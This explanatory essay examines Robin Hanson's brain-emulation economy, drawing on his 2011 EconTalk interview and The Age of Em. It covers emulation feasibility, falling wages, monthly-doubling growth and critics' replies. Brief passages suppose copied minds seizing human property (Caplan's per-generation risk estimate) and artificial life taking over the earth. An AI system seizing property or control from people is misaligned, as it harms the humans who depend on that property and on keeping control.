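# Robin Hanson's brain-emulation economy, on EconTalk and in The Age of Em

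## The EconTalk interview, the book and the premise of emulated brains

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since the 1990s that software copies of human brains could one day take over most of the world's work. He calls such a copy an em, short for brain emulation. An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave much as that person would. Firms could copy a skilled em like any other software, and Hanson concludes that wages would fall to the cost of keeping a worker running and total output would double about once a month. He discussed this economy with Russ Roberts on the podcast EconTalk in January 2011 and described it at book length in *The Age of Em: Work, Love and Life When Robots Rule the Earth* in 2016.

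Hanson came to economics from physics and computing. *Book Review* (2016), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, mentions a master's degree in physics and work for Lockheed and NASA. He earned his doctorate in social sciences at Caltech in 1997, according to The Jim Rutt Show's *EP2 Robin Hanson*, and joined George Mason two years later. Roberts, also an economist, hosts EconTalk, a weekly podcast that began in 2006 and features long conversations with economists, historians, doctors, authors and others.

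### What an em needs

An em needs fast, cheap computers, a detailed scan of a brain, and a working model of each type of brain cell. The scan records each cell's location, connections and state. Each model uses a cell's current state and incoming signals to calculate its next state and outgoing signals. Starting from the scanned states, the computer repeats this calculation for every cell and passes the resulting signals to a robotic or virtual body.

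Emulating a brain doesn't require understanding how the whole brain produces thought. Hanson compares it to moving old software to a new machine, which a programmer can do without knowing how the software works, as long as they know the language it is written in. The economics also doesn't depend on whether an em feels anything, since it would act as if it did.

Neuroscientists now use a stricter definition. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reserve "emulation" for a model that reproduces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. They call a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but its answer about a childhood memory missing from the diary will probably be made up, whereas an em would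 remember or report that it could not.

The order in which the three technologies mature also matters. In *The Singularity and economic history* (2011), the physicist Steve Hsu agreed with Hanson that copying the brain was the most plausible near-term route to AI, because evolution had already produced the design. But he thought it might take well over fifty years, even though computing power would be sufficient sooner. Hanson commented under the post that the transition would be more disruptive if cell models came last. By then computers would be cheap, so the first ems could be fast and numerous.

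### From uploads to ems

Hanson had worked out much of the argument seventeen years before the interview, in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), an article for the magazine *Extropy*. He used the word "upload" for what he later called an em, and made the scenario conditional on artificial intelligence being hard. He argued that if computers reached the power of a human brain well before anyone knew how to program them with human-level intelligence, and brain science meanwhile produced good models of small brain parts, the first human-level software would be a copied brain. He assumed that running one at familiar speed would take 10<sup>15</sup> instructions per second and about as many bits of fast memory.

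The article's argument depends mainly on copying. A copied adult needs no childhood or schooling, so the upload population could grow as fast as factories could build hardware and lenders could finance it. Hanson expected this growth to select for the few people who were capable, willing to copy themselves and content to live on little, and their values to spread with their copies. He opposed attempts to delay the transition because he thought hardware would keep improving in the meantime and make the eventual change more sudden. He advised readers who might live to see it to hold mutual funds and real estate and not to rely on wages.

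The 1994 article, which predates the word "em" and the book, is mostly about copying, wages and values. When Hanson later spoke to Roberts, he began with the history of economic growth. The book adds a detailed picture of em society, including its clans, which are groups of ems copied from the same person. Hanson calls the outcome described in the book his baseline scenario, meaning what standard academic theory implies once ems exist, with few further changes.

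### The conversation of January 2011

EconTalk released "Hanson on the Technological Singularity" on 3 January 2011. It ran for over ninety minutes, and Hanson noted that it was Roberts's longest episode in more than two years. "Singularity" here meant a sudden, drastic social change that brings much faster growth. The conversation opened with earlier jumps in the growth rate, which Hsu liked best. Eli Dourado wrote in *The behavioral economics of strong AI* that the later part turned to brain emulation and the collapse in the value of labor that would follow.

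Hanson quoted Roberts's response in *Roberts On Robots*, a blog post from the days after the episode. Roberts granted that Hanson made a crazy-sounding idea seem plausible, but he did not accept that cheap robots would simply drive wages down. He also saw a controversial reductionism in the claim that "all there is to our brain is its physicality", and added that as a religious person he could imagine something that no one can observe.

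Hanson answered the doubt about the mind by arguing that brains are large collections of cells that send each other signals. They are made of the same familiar ingredients as everything else, and scientists know well how the parts interact locally, even though they usually cannot calculate the large-scale results. He concluded that a good enough model of the parts and their connections must produce the same overall behavior as the original. This is hard to fault in principle if the brain is only a physical system. But it leaves open the practical question of how accurate a model must be to be good enough, and critics with no religious commitments focused on that.

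One of them was the writer Timothy B. Lee, who responded to the episode the same week in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*. He argued that one computer can emulate another because engineers wrote a specification that settles which details of the machine matter. Because a brain has no specification, he argued, anyone who models it must guess what to leave out, and small errors will grow until the model goes wrong, as they do in weather forecasts. A reader replied under the post that an upload could drift from the original in this way and still be recognizably the same person, since nobody cares whether it picks the same breakfast three months later. That reply fits Hanson's scenario well, because an employer needs an em lawyer only to draft contracts as competently as the original, not to repeat the life the original would have led. Lee's argument still has force if the errors damage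 competence, and nobody can rule that out by reasoning alone.

### Richard Jones and the missing digital layer

EconTalk's listings show that Hanson did not return to the program in 2016, when the book came out. Roberts did discuss brain uploading that year, on 4 April, with Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield who wrote *Against Transhumanism*. According to the episode's published summary, Jones argued that uploading is much less likely than its proponents suggest.

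Jones had made the case in full in *Your mind will not be uploaded*. He accepted that scientists would probably map all the connections in a dead, sliced human brain within decades. Such a map leaves out the electrical state of the living brain and the state of its molecules. To build a working model from the map, researchers would also need numbers for each synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another. Those numbers vary between synapses and change with use, and no one can measure them throughout a living brain.

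Jones's deeper objection rests on a comparison between the brain and the chip in a mobile phone. Engineers can predict the chip's behavior without tracking its atoms because they designed it to keep the physics of the components separate from the logic they carry out. The brain was under no evolutionary pressure to develop such a separation, and processing information physically remodels its tissue. Jones concluded that the brain's basic unit of computation is the molecule, so a true simulation would have to work at that scale, which is far beyond any foreseeable computer. He was confident that nobody alive today will be uploaded, but much more tentative about whether uploading is impossible in principle.

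Jones also reviewed *The Age of Em*, and Hanson answered in *Reply to Jones on Ems*. He wrote that evolution does design, and that it favors modular parts with distinct functions, such as organs. He added that engineers model bones and lungs without simulating every molecule. A brain processes signals, he argued, and any signal processor has to shield its signals from the many other physical changes inside it, so an emulation would need to copy only the few dimensions that carry the signals. As proof, he cited the 200,000 people with artificial ears.

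Both men claim too much here. An artificial ear replaces a single input channel, and its makers can ask the patient what he or she hears. Nobody has a comparable test for the tissue that stores a memory or a trained skill. On the other side, the molecular basis of synapses doesn't mean that a model must include every molecule, because a few numbers might capture their combined effect on the signal. Zanichelli and colleagues write that it is not yet known which biological details a faithful emulation requires, and that only experiments on small animals can answer the question.

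### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Those experiments have made real progress since the interview, nearly all of it in very small brains. The table draws on the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Wiring map | Recording of living neurons | Computer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | About ten complete maps | About half of the nervous system | Brain and body together reproduce basic behaviors |
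| Adult fruit fly | Complete, proofread maps | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole-brain models predict circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | About 80% of the brain | Models reproduce some responses to visual motion |
| Mouse | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 120,000 neurons | About a million neurons, 1% of the brain | Proof-of-concept models of cortex |
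| Human | About 1 mm³, with 104 neurons fully proofread | Tiny samples in clinical settings | Human-scale runs with highly simplified neurons |

The fly results favor Hanson, since models built largely from wiring have predicted real functions. The worm is less encouraging. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo that its author wrote with help from an AI model, points out that there is still no faithful emulation of the worm almost four decades after biologists mapped its roughly 300 neurons. The memo also notes that most current models freeze the strength of every connection. This matters a great deal for an economy of ems, because a frozen brain might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not learn a task or remember its instructions the next day. The rules by which connections change over hours and days depend on chemistry that researchers cannot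 track in an intact brain, and small errors in those rules could leave an em with an altered personality or worse.

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the cost of a human map to roughly $100 billion. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and paying people to check the tracing would cost a further $7–21 billion. Better software is now quickly reducing the cost of checking. The 2026 memo estimates that a human scan would cost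 about $4 billion, provided that engineers can combine a method that swells tissue before imaging with faster microscopes that so far lack the necessary resolution.

Running the result would also be expensive. The memo estimates that one em at human speed would need between 10,000 and 40,000 H100s, a standard AI chip made by Nvidia, mainly because the state of all its synapses has to fit in memory. At rental prices of $2 per chip-hour, the central case costs $40,000 an hour. Even if the em ran at five times human speed, an hour of its work would cost $8,000, against about $200 for a senior professional. These figures are rough, and cheaper chips would lower them. But they assume that an em needs several hundred times the processing Hanson assumed in 1994, and his labor market depends on ems costing less than people.

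### Whether ems would come before other AI

Hanson's scenario could still happen if ems arrived late, as long as nothing else took the jobs first. His 1994 article relied on his expectation that writing intelligent software from scratch would be one of the hardest design problems of all, an impression he had formed over nine years in AI research. He later asked other AI researchers about progress in their own fields and concluded, according to *The coming AI phase change* (2016), that human-level AI was still a couple of centuries away. The median answer in expert polls at the time was the 2040s. Ems had a good chance of coming first if AI took two centuries, but much less of one if it took thirty years.

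Events have gone against the longer estimate. The leading AI systems of late 2026 are large language models, which companies train on enormous amounts of text and other data without scanning anyone's brain, and they already do much of the writing, programming and analysis that Hanson's scenario left to human minds. This does not strictly refute the 1994 premise, which allowed that machines would beat people at many particular tasks and required only that output would still drop substantially without human labor. That remains true. But brain emulation is now at a much earlier stage than language models, which are in commercial use all over the world. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation.

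The 2026 memo predicts that AI will match people across most mental work within twenty years, probably within five to ten, and that human emulation will come later. Advanced AI could speed up the brain research, but the memo estimates that the physical work of scanning and testing would still take about a year or more. The first ems would then enter a labor market full of cheaper machines. Emulating a brain means computing everything it does, including whatever adds nothing to the job. The memo cites an estimate that about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second might be enough to match the brain's mental work by other means. That is the same order of magnitude as Hanson's 1994 figure for an upload, and hundreds of times less than the memo's figure for an em. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the upload era would end once human-level AI became available at competitive hardware costs, so if such AI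 arrives first, the era may never begin.

Hanson's later interviews suggest that he still expects gradual change. Turpentine's outline of a conversation with him about language models includes the claim that computing power grows exponentially while automation grows only steadily. In his introduction to another interview, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Richard Hanania reports that Hanson doubts "foom", the idea that an AI could improve itself to overwhelming power almost overnight. Hanania adds that Hanson does expect artificial life to take over the earth eventually, and that its rulers are unlikely to resemble present-day humans very closely. This forecast doesn't depend on whether those rulers began as scanned brains.

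## Why wages would fall to the cost of running a worker

Hanson derives his wage forecast from supply and demand. Suppose an em has learned to keep a company's accounts. Anyone with the right to copy it can load it onto a second computer and get another accountant with the same skills, memories and habits. The copy costs only its hardware, energy, cooling and space. If the wage is higher than that, the copy is worth making, because an employer that owns it keeps the difference and an em that controls its own copying gets another paid version of itself. But each new accountant does slightly less valuable work than the one before, so the wage falls as copies multiply. It stops falling at the running cost, because any further copy would lose money.

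Hanson gave Gizmodo a fuller formula, in which the wage for a type of job would equal the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training an em divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. In a hypothetical case, $1 million of training spread over 10,000 copies would add only $100 to what each copy must earn. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once ems copied from 1,000 people compete for jobs and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds are available. So "subsistence" in the book means anything from bare running cost to about four times as much.

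Rare talent would also lose most of its wage premium, because copying makes the most skilled ems as plentiful as any others. An employer that now hires few lawyers because they cost more than janitors would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors. Bryan Caplan, a George Mason economist who criticized the book at length, quotes this reasoning from it in *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It.

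### What the argument needs

Wages would fall this way only if ems were cheap to run from the start. At the $40,000 an hour estimated in the 2026 memo on brain emulation, employers would keep hiring people and the copying would never start.

The argument also requires ems to compete. If one group controlled all the ems with a particular skill, it could limit the number of copies and keep their pay high. Hanson assumes that ems have not organized to do this. His formula requires only two rivals for each type of job, though two suppliers can collude more easily than many can.

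Only a few ems need to be willing to copy themselves. If 999 accountants out of 1,000 refuse to work for running costs, copies of the remaining one can fill every vacancy.

Finally, nobody can effectively limit the number of copies. Hanson accepts that minimum-wage laws could raise pay where they apply, and that strong global regulation of copying could prevent the fall entirely. But he thinks such regulation would need intrusive surveillance that is hard to manage. He predicted in answers to Reddit users, reprinted in Afflictor's *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild*, that most places would proceed slowly, with commissions and small trials, while a few would let ems multiply and quickly come to dominate the world economy. His wage forecast therefore depends partly on his growth forecast, because cautious governments could keep their limits for a long time if the permissive places grew only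 a little faster.

### The parallel with Malthus

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that when population can grow faster than output, wages fall to near subsistence. In his theory, the extra workers are children, who take years to grow up. Caplan considers the theory a colossal failure for biological humans over the past few centuries, but he agrees with Hanson that it would apply to minds that people can copy like software.

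Bill Woolsey, a reader who commented on a later exchange between the two economists at Econlib (2016), asked why ems would multiply. Malthus relied on the sex drive, and ems do not produce copies as a side effect of pleasure. In Hanson's argument, employers copy ems because it is profitable. If many separate employers each want one more, the population can reach a trillion without anyone wanting that total. Woolsey also asked why the humans in charge would let so many resources go into em hardware. They might well prefer not to, but any one owner who held back would give up income without changing the total much, so stopping the growth would take the kind of collective limit that Hanson doubts.

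The wage floor also differs from Malthus's. In his theory, pay below subsistence eventually shrinks the workforce, which pushes pay up again. An em could live on much less than a person needs, so pay could stay far below human subsistence.

### An invented example

Suppose output equals K<sup>1/3</sup> × L<sup>2/3</sup>, where K is capital, such as factories and machines, and L is the number of workers, human or em. The wage starts at $50,000 a year, and an em costs $2,000 a year to run, including its computer. All these numbers are invented.

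In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the output that one more worker would add. With this formula and fixed capital, the wage is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of workers. For the wage to fall 25-fold to $2,000, the number of workers must grow 15,625-fold (25 × 25 × 25). Output and the return on each unit of capital then both rise 625-fold.

| | Before ems | Ems added, capital fixed | Capital then doubles, more ems added |
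|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1 | 15,625 | 31,250 |
| Capital | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Output | 1 | 625 | 1,250 |
| Return per unit of capital | 1 | 625 | 625 |
| Wage | $50,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

The last column shows the effect of growing capital as well. If firms doubled their capital and added no ems, the wage would rise by 26%, to about $2,520. But a new em would then bring in more than it cost, so firms would make more copies until the wage fell back to $2,000. Better technology would have the same effect. Wages could stay high only while capital and technology raised the demand for workers faster than factories could supply em hardware.

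The 625-fold gain in output deserves less trust than the fall in wages. Economists use such formulas for economies where the number of workers per machine changes slowly, and a real factory couldn't make much use of 15,625 times its present staff. If the value of extra workers fell faster than the formula implies, wages would reach $2,000 with fewer ems and a much smaller rise in output.

### Roberts on complementary labor

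Roberts doubted that wages would fall, because some types of labor might be complementary. Two types of labor are complementary when more of one makes the other more valuable, as extra builders do for an architect. If such types existed, he told Hanson in the 2011 interview, as quoted in *Roberts On Robots*, they would "increase the wage rate of some people". Roberts spoke of "complicated secondary effects", and by Hanson's account he also doubted that cheap immigrant labor lowers wages.

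Hanson answered that prices usually fall when something rapidly gets cheaper to make and producers can easily make much more of it. He thought Roberts would accept this for computer memory. He then imagined trillions of immigrants waiting offshore, all willing to work for a dollar an hour. If a country let in everyone who wanted to come, he argued, wages would fall to a dollar an hour. He maintained that, all things considered, wages would probably fall.

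A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that wages did not fall when machines replaced human muscle around 1900, or when computers took over clerical work in the 1980s. That history supports Roberts, but those machines did only some tasks and made the people who did the rest more productive, whereas an em could do the rest too. In the invented example, capital is the complement to em labor, and its owners gain enormously. Human wages would be protected in the way Roberts suggests only if there were a lot of valuable work that ems could not do or that customers would accept only from a human.

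### Living on capital

Biological humans would lose their wages in Hanson's scenario, but they would start out owning the economy. In The Age of Em, he suggests they could live on real estate, stocks, bonds and patents, much as retirees do now. He expects their share of the world's wealth to fall while the total value of what they own grows quickly.

In this invented example, people's incomes would depend heavily on whether they owned capital. Before ems, the economy produces $75,000 per worker, with $50,000 going to wages and $25,000 to the owners of capital. Afterward, with capital fixed, the owners receive about $15.6 million for each original worker. Someone whose investments used to pay $80 a year now gets $50,000 from them, while someone with no investments can earn $2,000.

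Hanson advised people in 1994 to own assets, and on Reddit he added that they must buy them before they lose the ability to earn wages, since "After is too late." The book recommends, among other things, encouraging people to diversify their investments. This works like insurance because the assets pay off in the circumstances that destroy wages, but it does little for people who have nothing to invest. Caplan summed up the scenario at Econlib (2011) as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", referring to Julian Simon, an economist who was optimistic about population growth. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* replied that this really meant plenty for capital and subsistence for labor, which was Karl Marx's forecast.

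People without assets would need a share of someone else's gains. Hanson wrote in 1994 that total wealth should rise enough for everyone to be better off by accepting uploads, or at worst by taxing them. The invented figures are consistent with his claim, since a 1% tax on capital income would raise about $156,000 a year for each original worker. It is harder to say whether any government would collect the tax and pay it out, especially if most of the new capital were in the few places that had let ems multiply.

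Human income would also depend on ems respecting human property. Hanson hopes they would, because both groups would rely on the same legal and financial systems and ems would have social ties to humans. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, Caplan objected that ems would live through millennia in one calendar year. If each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, he calculated, the chance per calendar year would be around 40%. That figure implies about a hundred generations. At a thousand times human speed, which the book treats as typical, ems would live through about forty 25-year generations in a calendar year, making the risk about 18%. Hanson replied that he was offering a reasonable hope and could say little about what would happen after the em era, which might last a year or two.

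### Would ems live well?

Hanson tells readers who find subsistence wages frightening that almost all animals have lived at subsistence level, as did almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, and that a billion people still do. Caplan said that a middle-class American parent would feel worse, not better, on hearing that their child would share this fate. In the Econlib exchange, Hanson said that he could call a fact "worth remembering" without telling people not to worry, and that it was not his job to make them like the em era. Caplan thought Hanson presented the era favorably and then claimed only to describe it when someone objected.

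Caplan is right that a hardship is no easier to bear because it was common. Hanson's better argument is that poverty would be physically different for an em. Ems might work twelve hours of each subjective day, but they need not suffer hunger, sickness, exhaustion or grime. In virtual reality, beautiful surroundings and good entertainment would cost little. Since most ems would be poor, poverty would not carry the low status it has in a rich society. Ems who could no longer compete at work could retire in comfort by running very slowly.

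Caplan accepted that ems could live this way but asked why their owners would allow it, since owners could threaten ems with pain or deletion if fear makes workers more productive. Hanson had written that employers today almost never use pain, which suggests that it does not motivate people in advanced jobs. Caplan answered that free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, feared execution if they failed, and produced a bomb quickly.

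Hanson replied that most people in history were not slaves, even when competition was strong, and that slaves in Nazi Germany and Stalinist Russia were not known for high productivity. He wrote that threats seem to help mainly with routine physical work, and that ems are best compared with the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody motivates with torture. Caplan said the camps had low output because their main aim was to crush enemies. Slave owners usually use punishment poorly, he said, because they do not know how much each slave can do. If they execute everyone below the 90th percentile, they kill 90% of their workforce. He said the owner of thousands of copies of one person would know much better what each could achieve.

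In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked for academic evidence that tortured or robot-like workers are the most productive in modern jobs, noting that Caplan had cited none. But Caplan pointed out that the research Hanson relied on mostly concerns workers who can leave, so it cannot show how best to motivate workers who can't. Hanson also argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. That holds if pay equals running cost, but his own range allows pay of four times running cost, in which case an owner could keep up to three-quarters of it. The two also disagree about property, since Caplan expects ems to own nothing. Standard wage theory is not enough to predict how ems would live, because the same low wage is compatible with a comfortable free worker and a terrorized slave.

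### AI that is not an em

The copying argument does not require the worker to be a scanned brain. Hanson's 2011 summary was that cheap robots getting rapidly cheaper should lower wages "for tasks they do". In the book he focused mostly on ems because he expected other AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, and the em economy to double many times before human-level AI software appeared. He briefly discussed faster AI progress as one variation. Now that AI has advanced far ahead of brain emulation, that variation looks more likely than the main scenario.

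Some of the argument's conditions are easier to meet with ordinary software, which can be copied without its consent. In *The behavioral economics of strong AI* (2011), Dourado wrote that people would often prefer a tool to an em, because a tool needs no small talk and does not mind constant monitoring. Full substitution is harder to meet. An em could do whatever the original person could, but another kind of AI might do most of a job and leave the rest to people, whose wages could then rise for the reason Roberts gave.

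Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, assumes full substitution, defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical ones. He starts from the same type of formula as the invented example and argues that AGIs could multiply much faster than traditional capital. For example, the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railroad network would be a huge task. But AGIs could also help build capital and invent better technology, so he thinks wages might hold steady or rise for many years.

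Barnett is more pessimistic about the long run because some resources, such as land, cannot grow with investment. If labor and capital both double but land does not, output less than doubles and wages fall. Innovation can make up for this only while it continues, and he argues that physics must eventually limit it. Even 1% annual productivity growth would multiply output per unit of input by about 10<sup>129</sup> over 30,000 years. He guesses that human wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within twenty years and a two-in-three chance within a hundred. He also argues that comparative advantage, a common reply to this worry, does not guarantee subsistence wages. People could still find work at which they give up less than a machine would, and gain from trade, but that work might not pay enough to buy food.

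A newer model by Konrad Kording and a co-author gives a different result. As the podcast Justified Posteriors describes it, the model divides the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector, and both output and wages level off even if AI grows without limit. This result depends on the physical sector remaining a bottleneck, so capable robots could change it. Hanson expects perhaps a fifth of ems to do physical work, so they would not leave that work to humans.

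The economist Anton Korinek told Clearer Thinking in 2026 that labor now receives about two-thirds of the economy's income, and that this share will shrink as AI replaces workers, because AI and robots count as capital. In Hanson's book, the share of income going to wages rises, mostly because he counts an em as a worker, even though most of its pay is spent on the computer that runs it. Human workers' share shrinks under either method. In the invented example, if the original workers all kept their jobs, their wages would fall from two-thirds of total income to about 0.004%.

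## Why the economy might double every month

Hanson expects the copying that lowers wages to speed up growth enormously. EconTalk's description of the January 2011 episode gives his forecast as world output doubling every two weeks, compared with about every 15 years now, which is growth of less than 5% a year. In *The Age of Em* he settled on a doubling time of one month. Over a year, monthly doubling would make output 4,096 times as large (2<sup>12</sup>), while doubling every two weeks would make it about 67 million times as large (2<sup>26</sup>).

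He supports these figures with the history of past accelerations and with an estimate of how fast factories could copy themselves.

### Past accelerations

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treated history as a series of growth modes, long periods in which output grows at a roughly steady rate. He estimated that output doubled about every 225,000 years when people lived by foraging, about every 910 years once they farmed, and about every 15 years recently. For the foraging era, he inferred growth from population, because extra output mostly fed extra people. The population grew from about ten thousand human ancestors two million years ago to about four million people ten thousand years ago, a 400-fold increase, or between eight and nine doublings.

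| Transition | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | Speedup | Same speedup applied to 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging to farming | 225,000 years | 910 years | 247 times | About three weeks |
| Farming to industry | 910 years | 15 years | 61 times | About three months |

The extrapolation is based on only two transitions, and their speedups differ by a factor of four. The pattern doesn't show that a third transition must come.

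Neither row gives two weeks. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson wrote that a speedup of 60 to 250 times would make the economy double every week to month, but starting from a 15-year doubling time, that speedup gives three weeks to three months. His range fits a starting doubling time of about six years, which is close to a figure in the 1998 paper. In the version of the model he preferred, industry's own doubling time is 6.3 years, and the world is still partway through a slow change from the older mode. Dividing 6.3 years by the two speedups in that version, and by a third speedup from the earlier growth of animal brains, gave 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks.

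In that version, industry would begin to outweigh the older mode in 2020. By the model's formula, growth at that point would be the average of the two modes' rates, or about 5.5% a year. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend. This slower growth counts against the 6.3-year figure, and so against doubling every two weeks.

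Hanson also fitted a simpler model in which the modes just add up. Its forecasts for the next doubling time ran from under three weeks to four years. When he gave each model only the data up to 1900, the simpler one predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the preferred one 22-fold. The actual increase was 37-fold, so the simpler model came closer, though its forecast of the next doubling time is less precise.

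The data are also thin. Hanson had 54 estimates of world output, and the oldest depend on what geneticists infer about prehistoric populations. In a discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, a commenter who had built a model of this kind wrote that "the data are so bad" that elaborate mathematics might add little to verbal debate. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson called the historical pattern a weak clue, though one of the few concrete ones.

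The pattern would deserve more trust if the earlier jumps had a known cause that could recur. *Explosive Growth from Substitution* describes a 2025 study by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, who fitted a growth model to centuries of British data. On this account, much of the growth of the Industrial Revolution came from production becoming less dependent on land, which people couldn't make more of. In Hanson's scenario, ems would remove the next such limit, the supply of workers.

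### Growth when factories make workers

People multiply slowly, so a country that builds machines quickly soon runs short of workers to use them. In the invented wage example, doubling capital alone would raise output by only 26%. Doubling workers too, which factories could do with ems, would double output.

A simple model shows how fast such an economy could grow. Let K be the stock of reproducible capital, meaning everything factories can make more of, including the ems' computers. Let Y be output per year and *a* the output that each unit of capital yields per year. Then

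Y = *a*K.

Let *s* be the share of output that goes into new capital and *d* the share of capital that wears out each year. Capital and output both grow at the rate *g* = *sa* − *d*, and output doubles every 0.69/*g* years (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). The replication time, 1/*a*, is how long capital takes to produce its own value in new goods. The figures below are invented and assume that 5% of capital wears out each year.

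| Replication time | Share reinvested | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 100% | 2.4 years |
| 1 year | 100% | 9 months |
| 5 weeks | 100% | 3.5 weeks |
| 5 weeks | 50% | 7 weeks |

If all output is reinvested, output doubles in less than the replication time because each new machine immediately helps to make others. For output to double every month, the replication time can be at most 44 days, even if nothing is consumed or wears out.

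Hanson's evidence that replication could be this fast is a 3D printer that can print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other parts took equally long, the printer could copy itself in about a week. If they took ten times as long, it would need about five weeks. He concluded that today's manufacturing could copy itself in a few weeks to a few months. But the printer also depends on mines, power stations and chip factories, and his estimate leaves out the time needed to copy those.

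Running ems faster would not speed up growth much, and Hanson calls the belief that it would a myth. A likely reason is that, by his estimates, hardware costs rise roughly in proportion to speed, so one em at 1,000 times human speed costs about as much as a thousand ems at human speed and does about as much work.

Hanson's own formal model gives a much slower boom. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, he assumed that computer prices halve every two years and that other technology improves by 1% a year. Once machines can do all human work, growth rises from 4.3% a year to 45%, and output doubles every 18 months. The doubling time falls below six months under slightly more generous assumptions, and lengthens to 27 months if people keep some jobs to themselves.

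The main difference from the simple model is that doubling all labor and capital raises output by only about 70%. Fixed land would have this effect, as in Barnett's argument about wages. The boom then depends on falling computer prices. If those prices stay constant in Hanson's formula, the economy grows only about 4.3% a year, even with intelligent machines. The economy can therefore double every month only if land and natural resources matter very little, at least for a while, or if technology improves much faster.

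### Energy, cooling, ores and delays

Energy would become a limit quickly. People use roughly one nine-thousandth as much energy as Earth receives in sunlight. If energy use doubled every month along with output, it would equal that sunlight in about thirteen months. Hanson expects em hardware to use much less energy than a brain for the same thinking, so output might grow faster than energy use. The em era might also last only a year or two, so this limit would not rule out a short boom.

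Hanson expects cooling pipes to fill about half the volume of em cities, and he expects ems to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on hardware. If energy and cooling doubled the capital needed for a given output, output would take about twice as long to double.

Delays are a bigger obstacle to monthly doubling. Suppose all new capital takes three months to start working. If the economy doubles monthly, output grows eightfold in that time, so each investment has to be eight times as productive to sustain that growth. The maximum time for capital to replicate itself falls from 44 days to about five and a half. Hanson expects ems to build quickly from modular parts and to accept buildings that don't last, which would shorten the delay.

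Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, made a much more detailed estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026). He used US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He added the equipment each industry needs, replaced all workers with robots and computers, and calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself with today's production methods. After allowing for poorer ores, a switch away from fossil fuels and construction delays, he found a doubling time of 1.2 years if factories ran at the level they could sustain in a national emergency, or nine months if every plant ran around the clock. With a plausible amount of consumption, these figures rose to 2.2 and 1.2 years.

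Binder assumed that equipment would take a month to come into use and structures six months. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. He estimated that miners now dig ore containing about 0.5% copper, and that this would fall to about 0.15% in an economy ten times as large. At around 0.1%, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminum could replace copper in most electrical uses. Building four times today's capital stock with current methods would largely exhaust the world's oil. These obstacles look manageable if output doubles every year, but monthly doubling would make the economy ten times as large in less than four months.

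Binder's result also depends on cheap computing. He assumed that a $425,000 server could replace more than a hundred workers. The 2026 emulation memo's lowest estimate is that one em would need 10,000 chips, which would cost over $500 million at that server price. Binder acknowledged in a comment that computing costs a thousand times higher could greatly slow growth, though he expected computing costs to fall.

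### Caplan's objection

Hanson writes in *Roberts On Robots* that Roberts's main doubts were about the mind and wages. Caplan called the growth forecast the book's "single craziest claim" in his June 2016 review on Econlib.

Caplan mainly argued that a real economy has hundreds of bottlenecks. Zoning alone could slow construction, natural resources and good locations are limited, and even the friendliest governments regulate. If ems were bad at any crucial task, people would have to do it at their usual pace. He also argued that almost all fantastic claims are false, so one this fantastic needs far stronger evidence than a printer and a historical pattern. In *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It, he took "much faster" growth to mean a few extra percentage points a year. But he agreed with Hanson that copying whole productive teams would help the best firms displace weaker ones.

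Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that someone could have used the same argument to rule out the jumps to farming and industry. Obstacles probably delayed those eras, but people eventually overcame them. He expected regulation and other obstacles to delay the em economy too, and said the book was mainly about what happens afterward. He asked whether Caplan really thought no one could ever overcome the obstacles, even when doing so might quickly let one city or nation dominate the world.

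Caplan replied that monthly doubling means overcoming an "accelerating series of bottlenecks", because bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles. He put the chance of monthly doubling at no more than one in a million, even if ems arrived. He predicted that at least 95% of economists who study growth empirically would agree with him.

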